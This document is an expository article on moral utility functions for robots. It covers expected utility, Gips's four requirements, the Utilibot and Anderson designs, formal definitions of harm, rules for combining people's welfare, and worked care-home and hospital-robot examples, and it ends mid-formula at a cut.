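# Moral utility functions for robots: scoring benefits and costs to people, and whether the calculation can be done in time

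## What a moral utility function is and what a robot needs to use one

A moral utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation a robot could bring about, higher when things go well for the people in it and lower when they go badly. To choose an action, the robot estimates what each option might lead to, scores those results, and takes the option with the best average score. The idea belongs to machine ethics, the branch of AI research that tries to build moral behaviour into machines. The averaging comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, and the instruction to count what happens to people comes from utilitarian moral philosophy. Some proposals of this kind, such as the Utilibot, concern household robots, which work close to people, can help or hurt them, and often meet cases that no instruction covers.

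### States, histories and expected utility

For a robot in a care home, a *state* is a description of the home at one moment, as detailed as the robot's model allows, including where each resident is, who is asleep, and whether the floor is wet. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as fetching a glass of water or staying where it is. A *history* is a sequence of states and actions that runs from the past through the present into one possible future. (The AI textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* uses the word more narrowly, for what a machine has sensed so far and the commands it has already issued.) A *utility function* gives a number to each state or to each history. This choice matters because a promise the robot made yesterday may not appear in a description of the home today.

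The robot seldom knows which result an action will have, so it works with *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

Here $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the robot does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The robot picks the action with the highest total. Some theorists interpret the probabilities as degrees of belief and others as objective chances. In a robot, they come from the predictive model its designers installed, so a robot with a poor model can follow the formula exactly and still choose badly.

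### Judging actions by their results

The moral half of the proposal is consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. On this view, breaking a promise can be wrong only because of its effects on people. According to classical utilitarianism, the most familiar version, the right act is the one that produces the largest total of pleasure minus pain, with everyone's counting equally.

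The encyclopedia splits classical utilitarianism into eleven claims and describes most pairs of them as logically independent. A robot designer can therefore keep the claim that everyone's welfare counts while dropping pleasure as the measure of welfare, or can give extra weight to people who are badly off. An objection to one claim also need not defeat the others. For example, Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would feed a person pleasant illusions for life, is an objection to the claim that pleasure is the only good. A designer who accepts it needs to change only what $U$ measures.

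A robot cannot apply one of the eleven claims, the classical utilitarian view that an act should be judged by its actual consequences, because it has to choose before it knows them. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a woman buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, the bus crashes, and the teenager dies. She acted wrongly if judged by the actual results, but well if judged by the expected ones. Another reference article, also called *Consequentialism* (2020), treats the best actual outcome as the goal and the best expected outcome as the means to it. A robot can choose only by expected outcomes, so a resulting injury does not by itself show that it chose wrongly.

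Most consequentialists treat utility as the standard for whether an act is right, but do not require anyone to calculate it before acting. Bentham said he did not expect people to run his calculus before every moral judgement. The encyclopedia compares this to golf, where the ball obeys the laws of physics although the golfer calculates no forces. A robot that maximises expected utility at every step uses the standard as a procedure for making decisions. This is more than Bentham asked of people, and it is far from obvious that a computer can finish the calculation in time. Some of the reasons for excusing people do not apply to robots, however. A person who asked at every meal whether the money would do more good elsewhere would soon give up, while a machine would not tire of repeating the calculation.

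A robot with a utility function is not necessarily a consequentialist. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, notes that a utility function can also implement theories that resemble deontology, the family of views on which some acts are wrong in themselves. For instance, a designer could give a very low score to every history in which the robot lies, whatever the lie achieves. The entry adds that someone can judge actions by their results without satisfying the consistency conditions (the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms) that a utility function requires. The moral utility functions discussed here satisfy those conditions, and their numbers represent benefits and harms to people.

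### Gips's four requirements

What would a robot have to contain in order to reason this way? Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a workshop paper that dismissed Isaac Asimov's famous Three Laws of Robotics as "laws for slaves", listed four components:

1. a way to describe the present situation;
2. a way to generate the actions open to the robot;
3. a way to predict the situation that each action would produce;
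4. a way to evaluate that situation, that is, to say how good or desirable it is.

A chess program already has all four components. It represents the board, lists the legal moves, works out the position after each move, and scores that position. Gips's robot would represent a care home instead of a board, and it would score how people are doing instead of how close it is to winning. Gips granted that predicting the effects of an action in the world is extremely difficult, but he held that only the fourth component, scoring, is ethical. The other three are engineering, since a robot built to steal would need them too.

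For the evaluation itself Gips gave a general form:

$$U = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

where $p_i$ measures how well things go for person $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that person's welfare receives. Much of the disagreement among consequentialists then becomes disagreement about the weights. An egoist gives himself 1 and everyone else 0, which, Gips remarked, "eases the calculations, but doesn't make for a pleasant fellow." An altruist gives himself 0 and others something positive. The utilitarian ideal is the same weight for all. How to measure $p_i$ so that one person's figure can go into a sum with another's is a harder matter, and Gips called it a tremendous problem.

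### A care robot and two people

Suppose the care robot is sitting with Ada, who is unsteady on her feet and should not stand up alone, when Ben calls from the next room. If the robot stays, Ada has company but Ben has to wait, and he may only want a drink or may be in pain. If it goes to Ben, he gets what he needs, and Ada will probably stay in her chair but may get up and fall. The figures below are invented, and both people are given equal weight.

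| Action | What happens | Probability | Ada | Ben | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Ben wanted a drink | 0.7 | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Stay | Ben was in pain | 0.3 | 10 | −30 | −20 |
| Go | Ada remains seated | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Go | Ada gets up and falls | 0.1 | −80 | 10 | −70 |

$$EU(\text{stay}) = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times (-20) = 4.2 - 6 = -1.8$$

$$EU(\text{go}) = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-70) = 9 - 7 = 2$$

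The robot goes to Ben because its utility function requires it to, although one time in ten it will return to find Ada on the floor.

The robot's choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. If Ada's fall scores −150 instead of −80, the four outcomes keep the same ranking, but the expected utility of going drops to −5 and the robot stays. The choice changes once the fall scores below −118. Multiplying every utility by ten, or adding a hundred to each, would not change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, where two sets of utilities rank dry, encumbered and wet in the same order but lead to opposite choices. The designer has to say roughly how much worse a fall is than an untreated pain, not just that it is worse.

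The robot's decision changes just as easily with the predicted chance of a fall. If the fall is again scored at −80, the robot stays if that chance is above about 15 per cent. An error of five percentage points in the prediction can therefore do as much harm as a badly chosen value.

Someone might look at the table and still want the robot to stay, because the worst possible outcome is much worse if it goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rival theories, lists this sort of risk aversion as one of four challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite value, goods that resist comparison, and imprecise probabilities. The usual reply is that if a fall is bad enough to justify that caution, −80 was the wrong number. This reply handles many cases, but it does not satisfy people who think −80 is right and still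 would not take the gamble on Ada's behalf, because they object to averaging itself.

The example also gives some reason to doubt Gips's claim that only the evaluation is ethical. The robot could perhaps have called a nurse, which might well have been better than both options, but the fourth component cannot score that action if the second never generates it. Likewise, a robot whose description of the room omits pain cannot count Ben's pain, whatever its utility function. Gips is right that a designer can check descriptions and predictions, but not values, against the facts. However, somebody has to decide which facts to describe and which actions to propose, and those decisions already favour some people's interests over others'.

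### The robot's own reward and everyone's welfare

Most of this approach is standard in AI, but a moral utility function scores benefits and costs to people. The lecture slides *Decisions under Uncertainty*, by contrast, define utility as the desirability of a world "to an agent", and the agent is a robot that can wear pads to protect itself and take a longer route to reduce the chance of an accident.

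Textbooks tell a rational agent to maximise its expected utility, which typically means its own expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. Kuipers (2016), in *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, described this as the normal practice. He allowed that a designer could define utility by the welfare of every participant in society, but he thought this much harder to do and wrote that people "seldom seriously proposed" it in AI or robotics. This is one roboticist's judgement of his field, which he did not back with a survey. Including other people's welfare is harder because a robot can read its own battery level and count of finished tasks directly, but has to infer Ben's pain from a voice through a wall.

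The mathematics does not require the narrow reading, because expected utility theory allows unselfish preferences and the designer decides what counts as a "reward". The two kinds of function can favor the same action in one situation and different actions in another. Suppose the care robot's makers give it 5 points for each call it answers and subtract 1 for the battery it uses. Going to Ben earns 4 points and staying earns 0, so the robot goes, which is also the better option in the welfare table. If Ada becomes restless and her chance of falling is one in two, the expected welfare of going drops to −30, compared with −1.8 for staying. The reward for going is still 4, so the robot still goes.

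Kuipers worried about many such agents acting together. His example was the Tragedy of the Commons, in which herders share a pasture. Suppose there are ten herders, and each extra animal brings its owner a gain of 1, while every herder, including the owner, loses 0.2 in grass. Adding an animal leaves the owner 0.8 better off, so each herder adds one. Each then gains 1 but loses 2. An agent that scored the welfare of all ten would calculate a net loss of 1 from each extra animal and would not add any. Kuipers took morality to be a set of principles for getting out of traps like this one, such as a limit on grazing or, in his simplest example, an agreement that everyone drives on the right.

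### One design for an explicit ethical agent

The usual terms for classifying such robots come from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Ethical impact agents have good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety built into their design, such as a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor thought robot ethics should aim at explicit agents and did not think they needed consciousness, since a chess computer plays well without it. The roboticist Winfield, in *How ethical is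 your ethical robot*, considered the step from implicit to explicit agents much bigger than the step from impact to implicit agents, and the remaining gap between explicit and full agents huge.

A robot with a moral utility function is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, but that term also covers other designs. A programmer could give the robot rules, such as the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten ("Don't kill", "Keep your promise" and so on), and a procedure for resolving conflicts between them. Or the robot could acquire dispositions by training, which Gips likened to Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts. Gips described a consequentialist robot, but he thought rules seemed to "offer more hope" because welfare is hard to measure. Kuipers wanted to combine parts of consequentialism and rules. He took the purpose of morality to be the welfare of everyone in society.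 But he thought a robot that must respond in real time needs fast rules triggered by patterns in what it sees, and slower deliberation to revise those rules over time.

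## Turning benefits and harms to people into one number

Before a robot can use Gips's formula, $U = \sum_i w_i p_i$, a designer has to decide whose welfare to include, what $p_i$ measures, which situation counts as zero, and whether the terms should be added at all. Two designs from the mid-2000s made the first two decisions quite differently.

### The Utilibot: one person's vital signs

*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) describes a home robot that would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen counter while looking after the health of the person it lives with. Utilibot 1.0 monitors only one user, because the robot would need a separate profile for each person it tracks. Version 3.0 would be the first to include a second person in the calculation, and it would also need tools from game theory. The first version's utility function therefore doesn't count harm to a guest who slips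 on the wet floor, and it doesn't combine the welfare of different people.

The robot measures the user's wellbeing by her vital signs. She wears a NASA sensor unit that transmits her heart trace, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. The robot scores possible outcomes from −1000 (death) to +1000 (optimal vital signs). In Cloos's examples, a fatal temperature of 108°F or more gets −1000 and a fever of 104°F might get −800. He thought this kept the scores from being arbitrary, because optimal human blood pressure is a fact about the species.

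Physiology may fix the two ends of the scale, but it does not fix the points between them, and the distances between points matter here as they did for Ada's fall. Suppose a drug will either cure the 104°F fever (+1000) or kill the patient (−1000), and the fever will persist without it. Cloos's illustrative figure for the fever is −800. If the probability of death is $q$, the drug scores $1000 - 2000q$, which is higher than −800 whenever $q$ is below 0.9. Cloos's figure puts the outcomes in a sensible order, but it is useless as a utility because a robot that used it would give the drug even at an 89 per cent risk of death.

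Cloos called the decision software the Wellnet. One module estimates the user's health and another estimates the dangers in the house. Both are dynamic Bayesian networks, which store the probability of each effect given its causes (a stroke given high blood pressure, a fall given a wet floor) and carry the estimates forward from one moment to the next. Statistics and expert advice supply the initial probabilities, a medical questionnaire adjusts them to the user, and sensor readings keep updating them. A third module adds the robot's possible actions and the utilities of their results.

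The last module, the planner, treats the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. It solves the MDP by policy iteration, which starts with a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, and works out how well that policy does from each state. The algorithm then switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats both steps until no switch helps.

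The robot would learn when the user tends to walk through the kitchen, check her calendar, and mop when she is least likely to come in before the floor dries. If it could not tell, it would ask her. If her readings suggested a stroke, it would call an ambulance, give her oxygen and an aspirin, and send her vital signs ahead. Doctors now advise against aspirin before a brain scan, because some strokes are bleeds that aspirin can worsen. Changing the utilities would not fix this error, because the robot would still predict the aspirin's effects wrongly.

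Cloos designed the Utilibot from components that other researchers had published and proposed testing it in a laboratory home with enough sensors to detect every relevant state, but reported no working robot or trial. Later versions were meant to measure pleasure and pain by questionnaire, and eventually something closer to happiness.

### The Andersons' program: pleasure, duration and probability

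Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen did write a program, although it gave advice and did not control a robot. It implemented hedonistic act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the pleasure minus pain it produces. The user enters the people affected and, for each action and each person, the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure on a scale from 2 to −2, its duration (in days, for example) and its probability. For each action the program then computes

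$$\text{total net pleasure} = \sum_{i} I_i \times D_i \times P_i$$

where $i$ runs over the people affected, and it recommends the action with the highest total.

Suppose Ben has asked the care home to swap his noisy room for Ada's quiet one. Clara, who lives next to Ben, would miss him for a few days. With invented figures:

| Action | Person | Intensity | Days | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
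| Swap | Ben | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Swap | Ada | −1 | 10 | 0.9 | −9 |
| Swap | Clara | −1 | 5 | 0.6 | −3 |
| Leave | Ben | −1 | 10 | 0.9 | −9 |
| Leave | Ada | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Leave | Clara | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |

Swapping totals 4 and leaving things alone totals −2, so the program recommends the swap. Unlike the Utilibot, the program handles any number of people and gives them equal weight. The Andersons expected it to make fewer arithmetic mistakes than a person, to be free of a person's bias toward friends, and to be able to prompt the user to consider actions she had overlooked.

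The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs contain some strong moral claims. If mild discomfort scores −1 per day and the scale stops at −2, a day of the worst possible agony counts the same as two days of mild discomfort. A wider scale would let the designer score agony as a hundred times worse, but someone would still have to choose that ratio.

The formula also omits part of Bentham's original list. Lander University's notes on his calculus give intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (how soon the feeling comes) as the factors that matter to a pleasure considered by itself, followed by fecundity and purity. A pleasure is fecund if it tends to lead to more pleasure, and pure if it does not tend to lead to pain. Leaving out propinquity is easy to defend, because a headache next week hurts as much as one today. But without fecundity and purity, a robot pouring Ben a third whisky counts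 his enjoyment that evening and not his hangover the next morning, unless someone enters the hangover separately.

Instead of pleasure, a robot could score the fulfilment of preferences, which Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* identifies as the most plausible definition of the moral good for a machine. The choice matters when someone wants something that is bad for her. If Ada, who is unsteady, wants to stand up by herself, a robot that scores vital signs will try to keep her in the chair, while one that scores preferences has a reason to let her try. Preferences are easier to observe than pleasure because Ada can state them. But she may be wrong about how likely she is to fall, so the designer has to decide whether the robot should serve the preference she has or the one she would have if she knew the risk.

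### Why harm needs a baseline

If the robot forgets Ada's medicine and she dies painlessly in her sleep, she feels no displeasure, so her entry in the Andersons' formula is zero. That zero counts as a loss only when compared with a baseline, such as the thirty pleasant days she would otherwise have had.

A robot that only picks the action with the largest total doesn't need a concept of harm. Designers want one because law, medicine and most people treat causing a harm as worse than failing to provide an equal benefit. A robot can give harm extra weight only if its designers have defined it, and philosophers have struggled to define it. One philosopher, Bradley, called the concept "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it.

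Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, started from the most widely accepted account, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. "Without it" is vague, so they compare the action with a chosen default action, written $\bar a$. If utility depends only on what happens to the person, the expected harm of action $a$ is

$$h(a) = \sum_{y,\,y^*} P(Y_a = y,\; Y_{\bar a} = y^*)\,\max\{0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

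Here $Y_a$ is what happens to her if the robot does $a$, and $Y_{\bar a}$ is what would happen to the same person under the default. The maximum ensures that only cases in which the default would have been better count as harm. Expected benefit, $b(a)$, is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. The authors proved that the two always add up in the following way:

$$EU(a) - EU(\bar a) = b(a) - h(a)$$

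A robot that only maximises expected utility will accept one more point of harm for one more point of benefit. To make it more reluctant, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm, so that the robot maximises $EU(a) - \lambda h(a)$. Here $EU(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$, $h(a)$ is its expected harm, and $\lambda$ is the robot's aversion to harm.

The paper's medical example concerns a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments leave 80 per cent alive, so their expected utility is the same if utility is survival, but doctors reportedly prefer Treatment 1. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms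 10 per cent of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated. Treatment 2 also has a larger expected benefit (0.4 against 0.3), and the extra benefit exactly cancels the harm unless $\lambda$ is above zero.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) agreed that harm needs a causal model but changed two parts of the definition. Their baseline is a default level of utility, which need not be the result of any particular action. An event harms a person if it leaves her below that level and caused her outcome in place of a better one. Their test for causation is more permissive than asking what would have happened otherwise, because it lets the modeller hold some facts at their actual values while changing the action.

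The second change matters when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In their example, a military drone bombs a camp of refugees whom a rebel group was about to kill. The refugees would have died either way, so the bombing does not count as harm under the simple counterfactual test. Under the causal definition, the modeller can hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill them, so the refugees survive in the comparison without the bomb. The drone therefore harmed them, which is surely the right answer. A more general version of Richens and colleagues' definition can give the same answer by tracing only some of the causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues complained that it leaves the modeller too free to pick paths that produce the result she wants.

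*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), a companion paper, applies the same definition to the two treatments. It takes being cured as the default and compares each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. Treatment 2 therefore harms the 20 per cent of patients it kills, even those whom the disease would have killed. Of the 20 per cent who die after Treatment 1, four in five would have lived on Treatment 2, if the effects of the treatments are independent, so Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of all patients.

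| Choice | Survive | Harmed, counterfactual definition | Harmed, causal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

The last figure in the table follows from the same reasoning, since 92 per cent of the untreated patients who die would have lived on at least one of the treatments. It shows why the choice of default matters more here than the test for causation. Beckers and colleagues objected that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so a doctor minimising harm would prefer doing nothing to Treatment 2. The objection is fair against a rule that only minimises harm, but the rule that Richens and colleagues proposed also counts survival. Under their rule, Treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ and doing nothing scores 0.5, so the doctor would prefer doing nothing only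 if she weighted harm very heavily, with $\lambda$ above 3.

Under the causal definition, minimising harm alone can mean rejecting an option with much higher expected utility. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who is stable on medication (utility 0.5) and could have surgery that would either cure him (1) or kill him (0). If the surgery is fatal one time in ten, its expected utility is 0.9. If 0.5 is the default because the patient has grown used to the medication, surgery has an expected harm of 0.05 and medication has none, so minimising harm means keeping him on the medication. Beckers and colleagues present this as capturing the idea that one should not gamble when a good enough option is certain. But it gives up 0.4 of expected utility to avoid 0.05 of expected harm, which seems a lot.

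For the care robot from the first example, the choice of baseline can decide whether it stays with Ada or goes to Ben. If staying is the default, going harms Ada by 10 points when she stays in her chair and by 90 when she falls, an expected harm of 18. Ben gains 21.8 on average. The difference, 3.8, equals the gap between the two expected utilities, as the theorem requires. The robot will stay with Ada if $\lambda$ is above about 0.21. If the home's policy is that the robot answers every call, going is the default, staying harms Ben by 21.8 on average, and the robot goes whatever $\lambda$ is.

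Beckers and colleagues regard this sort of dependence as a strength. Someone who thinks of giving a friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them has not harmed the friend. If the friend is his caddy and has received a set every season, perhaps he has. The two cases have the same utilities and causal structure, and differ only in what it is reasonable to expect. Their definition makes disagreements about expectations explicit but does not settle them, so somebody has to write the expectations down for a robot.

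The list of available actions matters too. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, but its driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a fence and injures him. The manufacturer compares hitting the fence with a worse collision, while the driver compares it with being alerted, which he thinks would have let him avoid both.

Harm under the counterfactual definition is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without a treatment. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critique of that definition, notes that evidence for such harm exists only at the level of a population, where separate data on each treatment give bounds on it. In the medical example, a trial of either treatment would find 80 per cent survival against 50 per cent in the untreated group, and these figures fit any harm rate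 from 0 to 20 per cent. Telling the two treatments apart requires knowing how they work, and a care robot will often lack that knowledge.

Beckers and colleagues showed that deciding whether an event caused harm under the causal definition is computationally intractable in general, though they expect real models to have few enough variables for a computer to check every case.

### Combining the scores of several people

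Even if every person's score is right, a robot needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose the care robot is looking after Ada, Ben and Clara for a night and can divide its time in four ways. The scores are again invented, and any score below −50 counts as a grave harm, such as hours of severe pain.

| Plan | Ada | Ben | Clara | Sum | Worst-off | Half average, half worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
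| A | 90 | 60 | −60 | **90** | −60 | −15 |
| B | 80 | 30 | −40 | 70 | −40 | −8.3 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 0 | **10** |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | **5** | 5 |

A robot that adds the scores chooses A and leaves Clara in severe pain. A robot that looks only at the worst-off person chooses D, although moving from C to D takes 35 points from Ada and 15 from Ben to give Clara 5. A robot that uses the mixture in the last column chooses C. A robot that gives strict priority to avoiding grave harms first rules out A, then chooses B because it has the highest sum of the remaining options.

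Under the mixture, the robot chooses A if the worst-off person gets less than one-seventh of the weight, D if they get more than three-quarters, and C in between. No weight makes it choose B, so strict priority is a different kind of rule from a mixture that gives heavy weight to the badly off. A designer who wants strict priority has to build it in separately.

The best-known argument for the sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so that each person has a utility function and ranks gambles by expected utility. He assumed the same of the overall moral ranking. He then added that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the moral ranking must be indifferent too. It follows that the moral value $W$ of a gamble depends only on the list of people's expected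 utilities. Since $W$ must also average over probabilities, for any two lists $u$ and $v$

$$W(pu + (1-p)v) = p\,W(u) + (1-p)\,W(v)$$

and the only functions that behave like this are weighted sums, $W = \sum_i w_i u_i$, plus a constant. If $W$ also rises whenever one person gains and nobody loses, the weights are positive. Making them equal takes a further assumption of impartiality and a common scale for everyone's welfare.

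On these assumptions, the worst-off rule can make a robot reject an option that everyone affected prefers. Suppose the robot can give Ada and Ben 4 points each, or toss a coin and give 10 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Both prefer the toss, which is worth 5 points to each on average. But the toss always leaves one of them with 0, so a robot that scores each outcome by its worst-off person gives them 4 each.

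The robot could instead work out each person's expected score first and then look at the lower one. It would then toss the coin, but this ranks the toss (5) above either of its possible results (0 each), which breaks Harsanyi's conditions on the moral ranking. The economist Peter Diamond thought Harsanyi was wrong to rule this out. If two patients equally need the only dose of a drug, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to one of them, yet the sum is the same. Harsanyi's defenders usually reply that if fairness matters, it belongs in the description of the outcome, so that losing a fair toss is a different result from being passed over. This reply works only if the robot scores how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself.

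The common scale is the weaker point of the argument, at least for a robot. A person's choices don't determine the unit or zero point of her utility scale. If the designer multiplies all of Clara's scores by three, her choices among gambles stay the same, so her behaviour can't show which unit is correct. But the sums become −30, −10, 60 and 25, and the robot switches from A to C. One remedy is to run everyone's scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, as Beckers and colleagues do for a single person. Across people, this gives the difference between worst and best the same weight for a cheerful man who minds very little as for someone in constant pain.

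Harsanyi replied that people are similar enough for us to imagine ourselves in one another's place. Nurses compare patients' pain every day, and rough comparisons are often enough. In the table, A has the better total as long as Clara's true scores are less than one and a half times the ones the designer gave her. The sceptic is right that these comparisons are judgements, not measurements, but a robot that doesn't make them has no way to choose between Ada and Ben.

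Robert Nozick's utility monster is another objection to adding up benefits and harms. The monster gains so much more from every resource than anyone else loses by giving it up that maximizing the sum would require everyone to sacrifice everything to it. A common reply is that no such creature exists, and that real people gain less and less from each additional unit of a resource. A designer can also cap the scale. On the Utilibot's scale, nobody can gain more than 2000 points. But one person's gain of 2000 would still outweigh a loss of 1 for each of 1999 others, and a cap understates any suffering beyond it.

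A robot is more likely to give one person too much weight because it mismeasures their pain than because they really feel more. If it infers pain from the loudness of a voice, a resident who has learned to shout will get most of its time.

Strict priority avoids the monster when its victims suffer grave harms, but it handles small risks badly. The philosopher Alastair Norcross noted that most people think no number of moderate headaches is as bad as one premature death. Yet few would object if five million people each drove to buy headache tablets at a one-in-a-million risk of dying on the way, although about five of them would probably die. Norcross took this, together with a third judgement about exposure to poison gas, to show that such views rank outcomes in a circle. Beckers and colleagues think people are treating the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerating the unfamiliar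 risk of gas. That explains people's judgements, but a robot that copied them would ignore deaths from familiar causes. A robot that gave strict priority to every chance of a grave harm would never mop a floor, because someone might slip and die. Its designers would have to choose a probability below which it may ignore the danger, and that choice is the sort of trade-off strict priority was supposed to rule out.

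Minimising harm can also protect individuals if the defaults are suitable. In a famous case, a hospital could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. Beckers and colleagues say that killing him harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody, so minimising harm spares him. This result depends on a low default for the five patients. If the default for a dying patient is to stay alive, then by their own definition letting the patient die is a harm, and sparing the passer-by harms five people while killing him harms one.

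They also suggest summing the harms and adding a penalty to any option that does much more than the average harm to a group the designers have listed in advance. A group can be a single person. A large enough penalty works like a strict priority on avoiding such options, but if every option does this to some listed group, the robot must compare sums again.

### The robot that leaves a patient to recharge

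*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) uses a toy example to argue that no choice of utilities is sufficient. A hospital robot serves three patients in separate rooms, who may request anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. The robot has only the probability of each kind of task, because patients might always claim the highest priority if they could state one. At each decision it can answer a request or recharge, and once it starts charging it cannot stop until the battery is full.

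A robot may have enough power to resuscitate a patient who needs it now, but not to get back to the charging station afterwards. If it expects more emergencies later, leaving to recharge can have a higher expected utility than saving the patient.

They gave no figures, so suppose that a death scores −100 and survival 0, that resuscitation always works, and that there is a 90 per cent chance that two later patients will need it. The rules discussed so far give these verdicts:

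| Rule | Resuscitate now | Leave and recharge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −180 | −100 | Recharge |
| Fewest expected deaths first | 1.8 deaths | 1 death | Recharge |
| Half average, half worst-off | −75 | −66.7 | Recharge |
| Worst-off person | −90 | −100 | Resuscitate |
| Sum minus harm, $\lambda = 1$ | −180 | −200 | Resuscitate |

Strict priority for grave harms does not help the present patient, since there are grave harms on both sides and more of them if the robot stays. The worst-off rule does help him, but only because the later emergencies might not happen, and it would give the same answer if fifty people were likely to die later instead of two. The last row treats caring for the present patient as the default, so leaving him counts as a harm and the deaths of the later patients do not. This blocks the verdict whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.8. If staying were the default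 in the earlier example, the same $\lambda$ would keep the care robot beside Ada while Ben lay in pain next door.

Baum and colleagues proposed a more direct solution, a "deontic filter" that removes forbidden options before the robot maximises anything. If the task is urgent, the robot may only answer the request. If the task is minor and the battery would not last through it and the journey back, the robot may only recharge. Otherwise it may do either. This blocks the verdict with certainty, but the filter needs information about the task's urgency, which the designers have deliberately withheld from the robot. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the filter presupposes perfect knowledge of the present state, and they replace it with a system that weighs the principles by how likely they are to apply. The filter also allows the later deaths, however many there are, as would any rule that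 forbids leaving the patient.

Baum and colleagues accept this loss partly for the sake of trust. People who saw the robot leave a dying patient would not want it in their hospital. A utilitarian can answer that lost trust is a bad consequence and should be included in the sum. With the figures above, it would have to count for at least 80 points, most of the value of a life, to change the choice, which is possible if patients start refusing the robot's help. Baum and colleagues grant that a complete moral agent would take such effects into account, but they think present systems are far from that, and they want guarantees about the robot's behaviour before anyone switches it on.

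### What people expect of robots in sacrifice dilemmas

People may not object to a robot that sacrifices one person to save many. In 2015 the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments with a total of 316 participants. Each participant read about a runaway train in a coal mine that would kill the four miners on board unless it was diverted onto a side track, where it would kill one miner. In some versions a repairman could divert the train, and in others an advanced repair robot could. The story ended with the train either diverted or left on its course. Participants expected the robot, more strongly than the man, to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing.

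In three follow-up studies the next year, Malle's group again found that people blamed a human more for acting than for not acting, and a robot more for not acting. But when the researchers added pictures, the difference appeared only for a mechanical-looking robot, and participants judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a person. In 2016, Takanori Komatsu found no difference in how Japanese students judged humans and robots, but he, Malle and Matthias Scheutz later found similar patterns of blame in Japan and the United States.

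These results give some support for robots that add up lives, at least if they look like machines. But they come from short written stories, and they measure what people think of a robot making decisions about miners, not whether they would let one look after them. The miners are also all in danger already, and the outcome of each choice is certain. In the recharging case, the robot abandons a patient it can see in order to help people who have not yet fallen ill and may never. So someone can want a robot to divert the train and still consistently want the robot in the recharging case to stay with its patient.

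## Why the score must cover histories and not single moments

A robot that scores only the final state must treat a patient who lost a fair coin toss for a drug the same as a patient it simply passed over, because neither gets the drug. It has to score histories to tell the two cases apart.

### A past and a possible future

At the moment of choice, a history has two parts. The past, written $h$, contains the states and actions up to now, and the robot cannot change it. The future, written $f$, is one of the many ways things could go on from here. A moral utility function over histories gives one number, $U(h,f)$, to both parts together, and the robot picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

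$$EU(a \mid h) = \sum_f P(f \mid h, a)\, U(h, f)$$

where $P(f \mid h,a)$ is the probability that $f$ follows if the robot does $a$ after the past $h$.

Definitions of this kind are common in the mathematical theory of AI. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gave every finite history of an agent's actions and observations a utility $u(h)$ between 0 and 1. The value of a history is its own utility plus the best expected value of carrying on from it:

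$$v_t(h) = w(|h|-t)\,u(h) + \max_a \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

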